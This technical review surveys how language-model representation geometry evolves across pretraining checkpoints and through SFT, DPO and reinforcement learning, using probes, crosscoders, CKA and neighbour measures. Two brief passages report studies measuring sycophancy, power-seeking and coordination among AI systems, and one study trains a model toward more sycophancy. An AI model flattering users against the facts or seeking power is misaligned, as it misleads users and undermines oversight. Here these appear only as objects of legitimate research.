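Effective rank depends only on how the variance is distributed across directions, not on the mean or the total variance. It can therefore change while they stay the same, and vice versa.

| Four vectors | Average cosine | Effective rank after centring |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1), (10, 0, −1) | 0.99 | 2 |
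| (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (−10, 1, 0), (−10, −1, 0) | −0.33 | 1.06 |

The first set is highly anisotropic in Jeong's sense, but its variance is split evenly between two directions. The second is anisotropic in the other sense because nearly all its variance lies along one line, yet its average cosine is as low as four vectors allow. A model's variance could become more concentrated during late pretraining while its average cosine falls, in which case both studies' descriptions would be correct.

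Without centring, the mean counts as one very large direction, and the effective rank of the first set falls from 2 to 1.06. Researchers who skip centring could mistake a growing shared direction for compression.

### Training as lossy compression

Compression can also mean discarding information, as MP3 encoding discards sounds that listeners can't hear. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) applies this idea to pretraining. It compares how much information a representation contains about the preceding tokens (its complexity) with how much it contains about the following ones (its expressivity). An ideal compression keeps only the information that helps with prediction, so the ratio of expressivity to complexity is 1.

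They estimated complexity in four steps:

1. Rescale every token's vector to length 1.
2. Divide each vector's weight among 100 random points on a sphere, with more going to the nearest points.
3. Average these weights over all vectors and calculate their entropy, which is high when the vectors point in many directions.
4. Repeat the calculation separately for each preceding token or short sequence, and subtract the average result.

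The calculation for expressivity groups the vectors by what follows instead. Conklin and colleagues averaged both quantities over all layers.

The representations of OLMo 2 7B and 32B first expanded and then compressed, approaching the ideal ratio as the training loss levelled off. Those of OLMo 2 1B expanded but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the ideal ratio. SmolLM2 1.7B did not get close to it either. Conklin and colleagues suggest that models below about 7 billion parameters struggle to compress so much data.

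Their Pythia results don't fit a simple size threshold. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding when training ended. They think Pythia's training run was too short for the larger model to compress, while the smaller one could do so more easily. The ratio of training tokens to parameters supports this explanation. Compression appeared at about 210 tokens per parameter in Pythia 1.4B and 570 in OLMo 2 7B. It did not appear at 43 in Pythia 6.9B, and there was little of it at 4,000 in OLMo 2 1B and 6,500 in SmolLM2 1.7B. Five runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the balance of data and size matters more than either alone.

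Li and colleagues did find late compression in Pythia 6.9B, and report the same phases in OLMo 2 1B. The two studies' results may conflict because they measure different things. Conklin and colleagues include every layer and token, and don't subtract the mean. If a shared direction grew stronger, all the vectors would move towards the same few points on the sphere, which would tend to lower both complexity and expressivity. Their measure of compression therefore depends partly on the shared direction, which also raises Jeong's average cosine but is excluded from effective rank.

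Across 47 finished models, the ratio of expressivity to complexity had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, but only 0.07 with performance on the one that tests instruction following. These are again only correlations, and the models aren't independent cases because they come from just six families.

Performance correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with preference information, which is how much information the representations contain about whether raters preferred or rejected an answer. Post-training increased preference information in Llama and Gemma 3 models, though not consistently in earlier Gemma models. It barely changed complexity, which is compatible with the rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues found during SFT and DPO, because a model can spread its variance over more directions without retaining more information about the tokens it has read.

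## When individual concepts take shape during pretraining

Effective rank describes a model's representations as a whole, so it can't show when the model learns any particular concept. To find out, researchers have tracked moral values, numbers, months, emotions and grammar across the checkpoints of single training runs. Probes can often detect a concept within the first few percent of pretraining, well before the model can use it reliably, though some of these delays between detection and use come from how researchers measure them.

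### Six moral foundations in OLMo 2 1B

In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked all six across 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo 2 1B, or about 76 billion tokens. For each foundation, the study trained probes to distinguish 32 moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones. A probe's weights define a direction, and the average cosine between the six directions measures how much they overlap.

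| Step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the layout settles by about step 2,000, while accuracy keeps improving until step 25,000. His figures support only a small lead for the layout. By step 2,000, the cosine had completed 89% of its rise and accuracy had completed 78%. Accuracy hardly changed after step 5,000, and the six directions slowly moved apart from then on.

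Comparing loaded text with neutral text doesn't automatically produce the overlap. In the finished model, six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic had an average cosine of 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral concepts. But moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and he didn't test whether emotion explains the overlap.

Noisy probes could account for part of the early rise, because the measured overlap would rise as the probes became more reliable even if the true overlap stayed the same. If each estimated direction has a cosine of $r$ with the true one, and the errors are independent, the measured overlap is about $r^2$ times the true overlap. With $r = 0.5$, a true overlap of 0.34 would be measured as about 0.085.

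In an earlier version of the analysis, the cosine switched between about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. This pattern was an artifact of running the probes in batches without a fixed random seed, and it vanished when Reblitz-Richardson fixed the seed. The accuracy curve did not reveal the problem, probably because each probe has 2,049 adjustable parameters and only 64 training sentences, so many directions classify the sentences equally well. The false jump was twice the size of the later decline from 0.34 to 0.29. Fixing the seed makes that decline repeatable, but measuring how much it varies would require running the probes with several seeds.

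### Fragility and the size of activations

Once a probe is nearly always right, its accuracy can't show further changes in the representation. Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes measuring the critical noise, which is the level of random noise added to the activations at which the probe's accuracy drops below 0.6. A representation with low critical noise is fragile.

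Suppose that every text lies at a distance $m$ on the correct side of the probe's boundary. Without noise, accuracy is 1 whether $m$ is large or small. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, accuracy becomes

$$\Phi(m/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This equals 0.6 when $\sigma$ is about $4m$, so critical noise keeps rising as the groups move further apart, even after accuracy has reached its limit.

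In the same 37 checkpoints, average accuracy on moral and neutral sentences was 0.94 at step 4,000 and 0.95 at step 36,000, while critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Most of that fall came from a change in the size of the activations rather than from the representation becoming more fragile. Doubling every activation also doubles $m$, and therefore the critical noise, without changing how the texts are arranged. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations in each layer to a standard size, critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Rescaling also removed most of the difference between layers. Late layers had tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after rescaling.

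When he fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three sets of texts, fragility differed between them, but probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in each case. Rescaled critical noise was 1.37 after training on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", 1.75 after training on fables, and 1.87 after training on Darwin. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference between the statements and the fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

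### Moral words before moral context

Many of the sentence pairs in both studies differ in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". The early dates the studies report may therefore show when a model separates moral vocabulary, rather than when it represents moral judgements. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which milder words change the meaning of an act, such as lying to parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother.

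| Distinction | First step with accuracy of 0.70 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral word | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 6,000 | 0.59 |

The distinctions emerge in exactly the order in which word counts can identify them, so their timing doesn't show that models learn morality before grammar. Training a probe on three types of sentence and testing it on a fourth, which has almost none of the same contrasting words, gives better evidence that the model uses context. On the fourth type, the probe scored 0.85 in the finished model, compared with 0.60 for a classifier based on word counts. The probe's score was at chance in the untrained model and levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000.

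### Numbers and months in OLMo 2 7B

The number geometry that base and tuned models share also appears early. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) followed ordered concepts through 11 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They gave the model short texts such as "The month of March" and measured how well a linear map could recover each item's place in an ideal shape, such as a circle for the months. They also tested how well the model could count forward by showing it three solved examples and then asking, for instance, which month comes three months after March.

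| Concepts | Geometry reaches half its final level (tokens) | Counting ability reaches half its final level (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, number words | 4–21 billion | 84–210 billion |
| Months, hours, ordinals | 4–21 billion | 630 billion–3.9 trillion |

The early dates show when information about order became available, not when the months formed a circle, because Hong and colleagues found that a linear map could often recover shapes that didn't fit the concept almost as well as shapes that did. Part of the delay may also come from the task, because counting forward takes several skills. If a task needs three skills and each works 80% of the time, the model succeeds only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

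They also tested whether better geometry helps a model learn. They fine-tuned the checkpoint at 9 billion tokens on 7,000 addition problems, with an extra loss that pulled the model's representations of numbers towards a helix, which combines a line with circles that track the digits. The model reached 90% accuracy on new problems about five times sooner than without this loss. A helix with the numbers in scrambled positions didn't help.

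Making the geometry more like the finished model's didn't help either. Hong and colleagues added a loss that pulled the representations towards the finished model's number geometry, reaching a CKA of 0.99 with it. In the checkpoint at 42 billion tokens, accuracy after fine-tuning was 17.6%, compared with 18.0% without the extra loss and 28.3% with the helix. Small models trained from scratch did benefit from the finished model's geometry, by 75–85% as much as from the helix. Copying it therefore seems to help a model that has no number geometry yet, but not one that already has its own. For a checkpoint that already has one, similarity to a mature model is a poor measure of how ready it is to learn arithmetic.

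### When the output layer lags behind

A model may represent a concept but be unable to express it because its output weights are still undertrained. The score for a possible next token $v$ is $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the last layer's vector and $w_v$ holds the output weights for that token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls these weights the readout.

By step 512 of Pythia 6.9B's training, a probe could identify almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. This can happen when the output weights don't use the direction that encodes number. For example, suppose the hidden state $h$ is (0, 1) after a plural subject and (0, −1) after a singular one. A probe can separate these perfectly. But if the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is" equal (1, 0), "are" gets the same score as "is" after either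 subject.

He et al. varied the readout's learning rate in models with 31 million parameters and measured the gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and by step 2,048 at a quarter of that rate. The final losses were almost the same.

This lag probably doesn't explain why OLMo 2 7B learns to count through months so late. The model's readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or roughly 38 to 118 billion tokens, although that peak wasn't statistically significant. This period overlaps with when the model learns to count through numbers, but ends long before it can count through months.

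### Steering towards anger and sadness

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that emotions take shape much later. The researchers lightly fine-tuned CrystalCoder checkpoints on dialogue, then added emotion vectors to their activations. The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before then. Steering towards fear also worked fairly early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust worked later and remained weak.

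These dates depend on how She and colleagues found the vectors. They took the first principal component of the differences between contrasting prompts, which captures an emotion only if the emotion is the largest source of variation in those differences. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a similar method on moral sentences, that component explained only 8–11% of the variance and classified the sentences poorly, although ordinary probes classified them almost perfectly. She and colleagues also used the same scaling factor at every checkpoint, so the intervention's relative strength varies if activations change in size during training. The 68% figure is therefore the point at which this intervention starts to work, and the model may have represented anger much earlier.

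### Matching grammatical features with crosscoders

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints learn different dictionaries, which makes it hard to tell which features correspond.

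A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint, and record the activation $x_c$ at the same token in each checkpoint $c$.
2. Combine these activations into one list of feature strengths, $f$.
3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's activation from that shared list, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint.

In symbols,

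$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Each feature has the same strength $f_i$ in every checkpoint, but its own direction in each one. If that direction has almost no length in an early checkpoint and is long in a later one, the feature emerged in between.

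Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this method to the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much deleting each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. For example, effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

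In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, important features included detectors for "man" and for the word fragment "-ans". By 4 billion, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the final checkpoint (286 billion tokens), although accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion. OLMo 1B showed a similar shift towards abstract features, which continued up to 3 trillion tokens.

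In the multilingual BLOOM 1B, many early features worked in only one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. Later features were more often shared across languages, though the overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped at 55 billion training tokens and had risen by the time the model reached 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages involved punctuation or brackets.

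Bayazit and colleagues assigned the labels by hand and acknowledge that this is partly subjective. Their measure of importance also depends on the model's output, which makes early dates harder to interpret. In Pythia, 1 to 4 billion tokens corresponds to about steps 512 to 2,000, and He and colleagues found that the readout changes most between steps 512 and 1,600. A feature that seems to become important in that period may have already existed before the readout began to use it.

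The training loss may also keep acting on a concept after a probe can detect it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the loss gradient concentrates on the directions that probes use for 12 concepts. This concentration first peaked before probe scores rose most steeply for 11 concepts in Pythia 410M and 9 in Pythia 1B, and some concepts had several peaks. But the comparison favours early peaks because it uses the first clear peak even if a larger one follows.

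### Knowledge and reasoning in OLMo 3 and Apertus

Other distinctions don't consistently become clearer with training. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad found that the separation between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank in OLMo 3 7B and grew in Apertus 8B, although both models became more accurate.

Their measure divides the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. This ratio can fall because the averages move closer together or because questions of the same kind spread out, even in directions unrelated to the distinction. In the residual stream of OLMo, the ratio fell while a linear probe's score rose from 0.81 to 0.85, so the two kinds of question did not become harder to tell apart. In Apertus, the ratio rose but the probe's score stayed at about 0.79.

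"Knowledge" and "reasoning" may also be labels for different subjects rather than concepts that the models represent. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions scored 0.76. Comparable classifiers that used activations from five finished models scored 0.77 to 0.83, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

The two training runs show that the ratio neither always rises nor always falls as a model improves. But if rises and falls were equally likely, two runs would move in opposite directions half the time, so chance could explain the contrast. The reported error bars cover only the choice of questions, not variation between runs. Separating chance from the effects of data and architecture would take several runs of each model with different random seeds.

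## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same base model

The term "instruction-tuned" covers several training methods, and they don't all change geometry in the same way. In Tülu 3.1, for instance, SFT and DPO raised effective rank and RLVR lowered it, but each stage started from the weights the previous one produced. When SFT and reinforcement learning start from the same weights, reinforcement learning generally stays much closer to the original geometry than SFT does. It can still change which texts are nearest neighbours, and it may change the directions that encode particular distinctions, though several common measures can't detect a change of direction.

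### Similar accuracy, different geometry

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on new tasks such as maths and chemistry questions. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of further training, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

Both methods used the same questions. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the example maths solutions and GPT-4o wrote the science ones. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score better than the group's average. The only reward was for a correct result.

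They then picked SFT and reinforcement-learning models with similar accuracy on the new task and ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through them. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. The SFT models also lost more of their earlier abilities on unrelated benchmarks.

The similarity score is a local version of CKA called CKNNA. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity between texts $i$ and $j$ in one model after centring, and $L_{ij}$ the same in the other. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if the two texts are near neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then

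$$\text{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \alpha_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

If $\alpha_{ij}$ were 1 for every pair, this would be ordinary CKA. Shenfeld and colleagues' formula leaves pairs that are neighbours in only one model out of all three sums, so losing neighbours doesn't by itself lower the score. In the original definition, each sum in the denominator covers that model's own neighbours, so losing neighbours does lower the score. Under either definition, 0.56 shows that SFT changed the local structure a good deal, but it isn't the share of neighbours that stayed the same.

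### Why reinforcement learning might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written, which were already fairly probable. SFT trains it to produce answers it might never have written.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.5 going to wrong answers. If training only removes the wrong answers, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. If the SFT examples always give the second answer, they become 0 and 1. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved further. The usual measure of this movement is the KL divergence between the new probabilities $q$ and the old ones $p$:

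$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is $\ln 2$ (0.69) in the first case and $\ln 10$ (2.30) in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model that is always right has the smallest possible divergence when it discards the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution that is always right, but only under conditions that real neural networks don't strictly meet.

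To test the explanation, they compared four training methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from correct answers were on-policy, meaning they trained on the model's own answers. SFT and SimPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, used fixed answers. Models trained on-policy changed less, as measured by KL divergence, and forgot less. So training on the model's own answers seems to matter more than learning from incorrect answers.

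The results also suggest that SFT can be as conservative as reinforcement learning with the right data. In a small image-classification task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model. The score of 0.56 may therefore be due as much to the teachers' answers as to SFT itself.

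KL divergence explains forgetting better than it explains changes in geometry. In the image task, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in hidden activations accounted for only 52% to 55%. A model's outputs and representations can evidently change by different amounts. Plotting CKNNA against KL divergence for all the language models would show how closely the two measures are related.

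### Features and alignment concepts

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two true base models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning on identical data. They used crosscoders to match features between each base model and its tuned versions, then compared the length of each feature's direction in the base and tuned models.

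Under both methods, most features had similar lengths in the base and tuned models, which means the models shared them. SFT quickly added many specialised features that then stayed stable, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6% before tuning, 76.1% after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and 30.1% after SFT on them. Some of the drop after SFT could come from answers in the wrong format.

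Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked at specific concepts in four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained the models on maths or programming, then measured seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and power-seeking. For each concept, they found the average vectors for positive and negative examples, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and calculated

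$$\frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_{\text{after training}}}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_{\text{before training}}}$$

SFT lowered this ratio below 1 for several concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, but changed it little for stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems. RLVR left the ratios close to 1. Scores on alignment tests also shifted more after SFT, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 after RLVR.

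Part of this difference may arise because Elcock and colleagues penalized movement away from the starting model during RLVR, while Shenfeld and colleagues did not. When Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to SFT in two of the models, the average shift in behavior fell from 4.7 points to 2.3 at the strongest setting. In one model, the ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 with a weak penalty to 0.92 with stronger ones.

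The ratio is a limited measure of geometry. It falls if training merely shrinks all the activations, and it stays at 1 if the vector between the two averages points in a completely new direction but keeps its length. The crosscoder comparison also can't detect changes in direction, because it uses only the lengths of the features' vectors.

### Is DPO closer to SFT or to reinforcement learning?

DPO trains on a fixed set of ranked answers, so it isn't on-policy. If only the source of the answers mattered, DPO should change the model's geometry about as much as SFT does.

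Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found much smaller changes with DPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the base model, to show more or less of two behaviors: sycophancy and repeating the same text. For each behavior, they selected the feed-forward units that best predicted it and found the main directions in which those units' activity varied. Let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be $r$ perpendicular directions of length 1 from two models. Their overlap is

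$$S = \frac{1}{r}\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2$$

When each set has a single direction, this is the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 when every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

Overlap with the base model averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. When DPO followed SFT, the overlap was about 0.60 to 0.72, so DPO did not undo the changes from SFT. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT rewrites a model's geometry, while "reward optimization" mostly changes how the model uses its existing geometry. But these runs included no on-policy reinforcement learning, so they support the claim about reward optimization only for DPO.

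DPO may also have preserved the geometry because it barely changed the behavior. The model's two behavior scores were 0.370 and 0.474 after DPO meant to increase sycophancy, and 0.342 and 0.436 after DPO meant to reduce it. With SFT, the scores were 0.886 and 0.646 after training meant to increase sycophancy, and 0.442 and 0.330 after training meant to reduce it. A fairer comparison would match the models on how much they had learned, as Shenfeld and colleagues did.

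If DPO does preserve geometry at equal performance, a likely reason is its frozen reference model, which discourages large changes. SimPO, which resembled SFT in the science experiment, has no reference model.

### Reinforcement learning after mid-training

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, which uses text that the model didn't write. They trained base models on about 27 billion tokens of general, maths, code and science text, then applied reinforcement learning. At each stage, they ran the same texts through three of the models, averaged the vectors over tokens, and calculated linear CKA at every layer.

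| Model (8 billion parameters) | Lowest CKA, base and mid-trained | Lowest CKA, mid-trained and final | Maths pass rate: base → mid-trained → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | 0.63 | 0.9997 | 16.9% → 75.5% → 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.9996 | 2.6% → 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | 0.9993 | 66.6% → 61.6% → 83.0% |

The CKA scores in the table are for maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Reinforcement learning also left CKA close to 1 on Wikipedia and general web text. The effect of mid-training varied by model and text. For example, Granite changed most in the last layer, while Llama changed most on web text in a late layer.

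The difference in how much the weights changed explains much of this contrast. Mid-training changed Granite's weights by 17.5% of their overall size, and reinforcement learning changed them by 0.03%. A CKA near 1 is unsurprising after such a small update. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of weight change.

CKA may also miss important changes because it is insensitive to low-variance directions. Llama's and Nemotron-H's pass rates each rose by more than 21 points during reinforcement learning, while CKA barely changed. The formula that Runwal and colleagues give, like Mitra and Kumar's, doesn't subtract the mean, which could also raise the scores. But this can't fully explain the high scores, because the same formula gave 0.41 for Nemotron-H after mid-training.

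### Global shape and local neighbours

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* that RLVR can reorganise local neighbourhoods with little effect on CKA. In their main example, they compared the vectors of individual tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, before and after an unusually long run of RLVR by NVIDIA. The tokens came from written-out solutions to hard maths problems.

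CKA stayed high, and a probe trained on the original model to sort news stories by topic transferred well to the RLVR model. But the average overlap between the ten nearest neighbours before and after training was only 0.48. Chan and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list, so 0.48 corresponds to keeping roughly 65% of the ten. For an SFT pair, the overlap was 0.07, or about 13%, though that pair began from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B.

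Two models can have high CKA but only moderate neighbour overlap. In the earlier example, two models that shared only their high-variance direction had a CKA of 0.9999. If every text is at either +10 or −10 along that direction, the texts form the same two clusters in both models. A text's nearest neighbours within its cluster then depend entirely on the low-variance direction, which the models don't share, so its neighbours in one model are unrelated to its neighbours in the other.

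The result seems to conflict with the CKNNA of 0.94, which is also a local measure. Differences between the studies may explain this. Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia paragraphs, while Chan and colleagues used maths solutions, the kind of text that RLVR had trained the model to write. Chan and colleagues' RLVR run was also much longer than usual. Comparing single tokens may also add noise, because many tokens in one solution are almost the same distance from each other, so a tiny change can alter the list of neighbours. Measuring the overlap for a copy of the model with slight random changes to its weights would show how much of the loss of overlap comes from these near-ties.

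Chan and colleagues also tested whether improving a model's reasoning improves its representations for other purposes. They turned four models and their RLVR versions into embedding models, which represent texts as vectors for search and classification. After identical further training, each pair's average scores on three sets of benchmarks differed by less than 0.7 points. RLVR therefore improved the models' reasoning without making their representations more useful for these tasks, which is hard to explain if models mature along a single scale.

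### How a direction can turn while a probe stays accurate

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger change after reinforcement learning. Nabi compared Qwen3 0.6B with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained with GRPO on maths problems. He ran 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions through both models and, for each model, subtracted the average vector for the factual questions from the average for the maths problems. The cosine between the two resulting directions averaged 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. New probes trained on each model still separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00.

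A new probe can use any direction that works in the model it is trained on, not just the original one. Suppose the base model's vectors for maths problems are centred on (1, 0) and those for factual questions on (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate. Training could then change the vectors in two ways that produce the same cosine.

| | Whole cloud rotated by 63° | New difference added |
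|---|---|---|
| Average vectors after training | (0.45, 0.89) and (−0.45, −0.89) | (1, 2) and (−1, −2) |
| Cosine between old and new directions | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of a new probe | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Accuracy of the base model's probe | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Distance between the averages | unchanged | 2.24 times as large |
| Distances between individual texts | unchanged | changed |

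In the first case, the texts' representations keep the same arrangement but are rotated together. Chan and colleagues prove that such a rotation affects neither CKA nor neighbour overlap. It also leaves RSA, the distance ratio and the comparison of feature lengths unchanged. Any of these measures would therefore show perfect preservation, while direction cosines would show a large change. In the second case, training leaves the original difference intact and adds a stronger one.

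Nabi favours rotation as the explanation. The two models' vectors for the same question had an average cosine of 0.49 in the last layer, so the change wasn't confined to one direction. But that doesn't show that the distances between questions stayed the same, as they would under a rotation. Fitting a Procrustes rotation on half the questions and testing it on the rest would distinguish a rotation from a change in those distances.

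Chan and colleagues provide some evidence that long reinforcement learning can mix a model's coordinates. They fitted a Procrustes rotation between the models in each pair and scored how closely it matched coordinates one to one, from 0 for complete mixing to 1 for a perfect match. The long RLVR run scored about 0.16, not far above the SFT pair's 0.11, while an RLVR run from Qwen3 4B scored 0.44. They nevertheless describe the long run's rotation as nearly one-to-one.

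Nabi's result is less certain because it comes from a single small model and a GRPO checkpoint from elsewhere. If the GRPO run started from different weights than those in the comparison, the cosine also reflects that difference. The perfect probe scores are also less impressive because a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached an AUROC of 0.99.

### What a base–instruct pair can show

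Wang and colleagues point out that comparing public base and instruction-tuned models mixes the effect of the training objective with the effects of the data, training length and implementation. Some developers don't disclose which methods they used.

If the geometry of emotions is nearly the same before and after tuning, as in five of Jeong's six model families, we can conclude that the recipe as a whole preserved it, at least as far as the measure can detect, even if the recipe is secret. Individual stages could still have changed the geometry in opposite ways that cancelled out.

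A large difference is harder to interpret. SFT is a plausible cause when the recipe includes it, but its effect varies widely. At least four of those five families went through SFT, and none dropped to anywhere near 0.56. However, the training answers and the measures both differed, and averages for 21 emotions hide changes in individual texts. Knowing which methods were used is also not enough to tell whether Gemma-3 1B changed so much because its base model was immature or because distillation had a larger effect.

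Even without knowing the training recipe, researchers can measure how much the outputs changed by calculating the KL divergence between the base and instruction-tuned models on the same prompts. This would show whether a model family with a large geometric change also had an unusually large change in its outputs. To attribute the change to a particular method, researchers need checkpoints saved between training stages, such as those of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, or separate runs from the same base model.

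## Whether models that differ only in random seed or language grow alike

If there is a maturity gradient across models, they should arrange concepts more similarly as they improve. The cleanest test is to train the same architecture several times, changing only the random seed or only the language of the training text.

Tests across seeds and across languages both partly support the claim that models grow alike. Pythia models with 160 or 410 million parameters that start from different seeds arrange sentences more similarly as training continues, but smaller ones become less alike after an early peak. Models trained separately on different languages are also more alike when trained on more text. Models' next-token probabilities grow alike less steadily.

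### Four phases in the outputs

The seed of a training run determines the starting weights and the order of the training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, changing only the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five copies of each size to measure how alike their predictions are. Their measure, convergence, compares the copies' output probabilities, not their hidden geometry. It is the negative of the KL divergence between two copies' next-token probabilities, averaged over pairs of copies and over 4,662 tokens of text. It is 0 when the copies give every token the same probability, and it becomes more negative as they differ.

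| Training steps | Tokens processed | Similarity of outputs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | up to 34 million | hardly changes | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16–256 | 34–540 million | rises sharply | overall word frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | 0.5–4 billion | falls sharply | words that depend on context |
| from 2,000 | from 4 billion | rises slowly, except in the smallest models | words that depend on longer contexts |

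In the second phase, the models become alike because they all learn how common each word is and make little use of context. In the third, they start to use context, each in a different way. The loss falls throughout, even as the models diverge.

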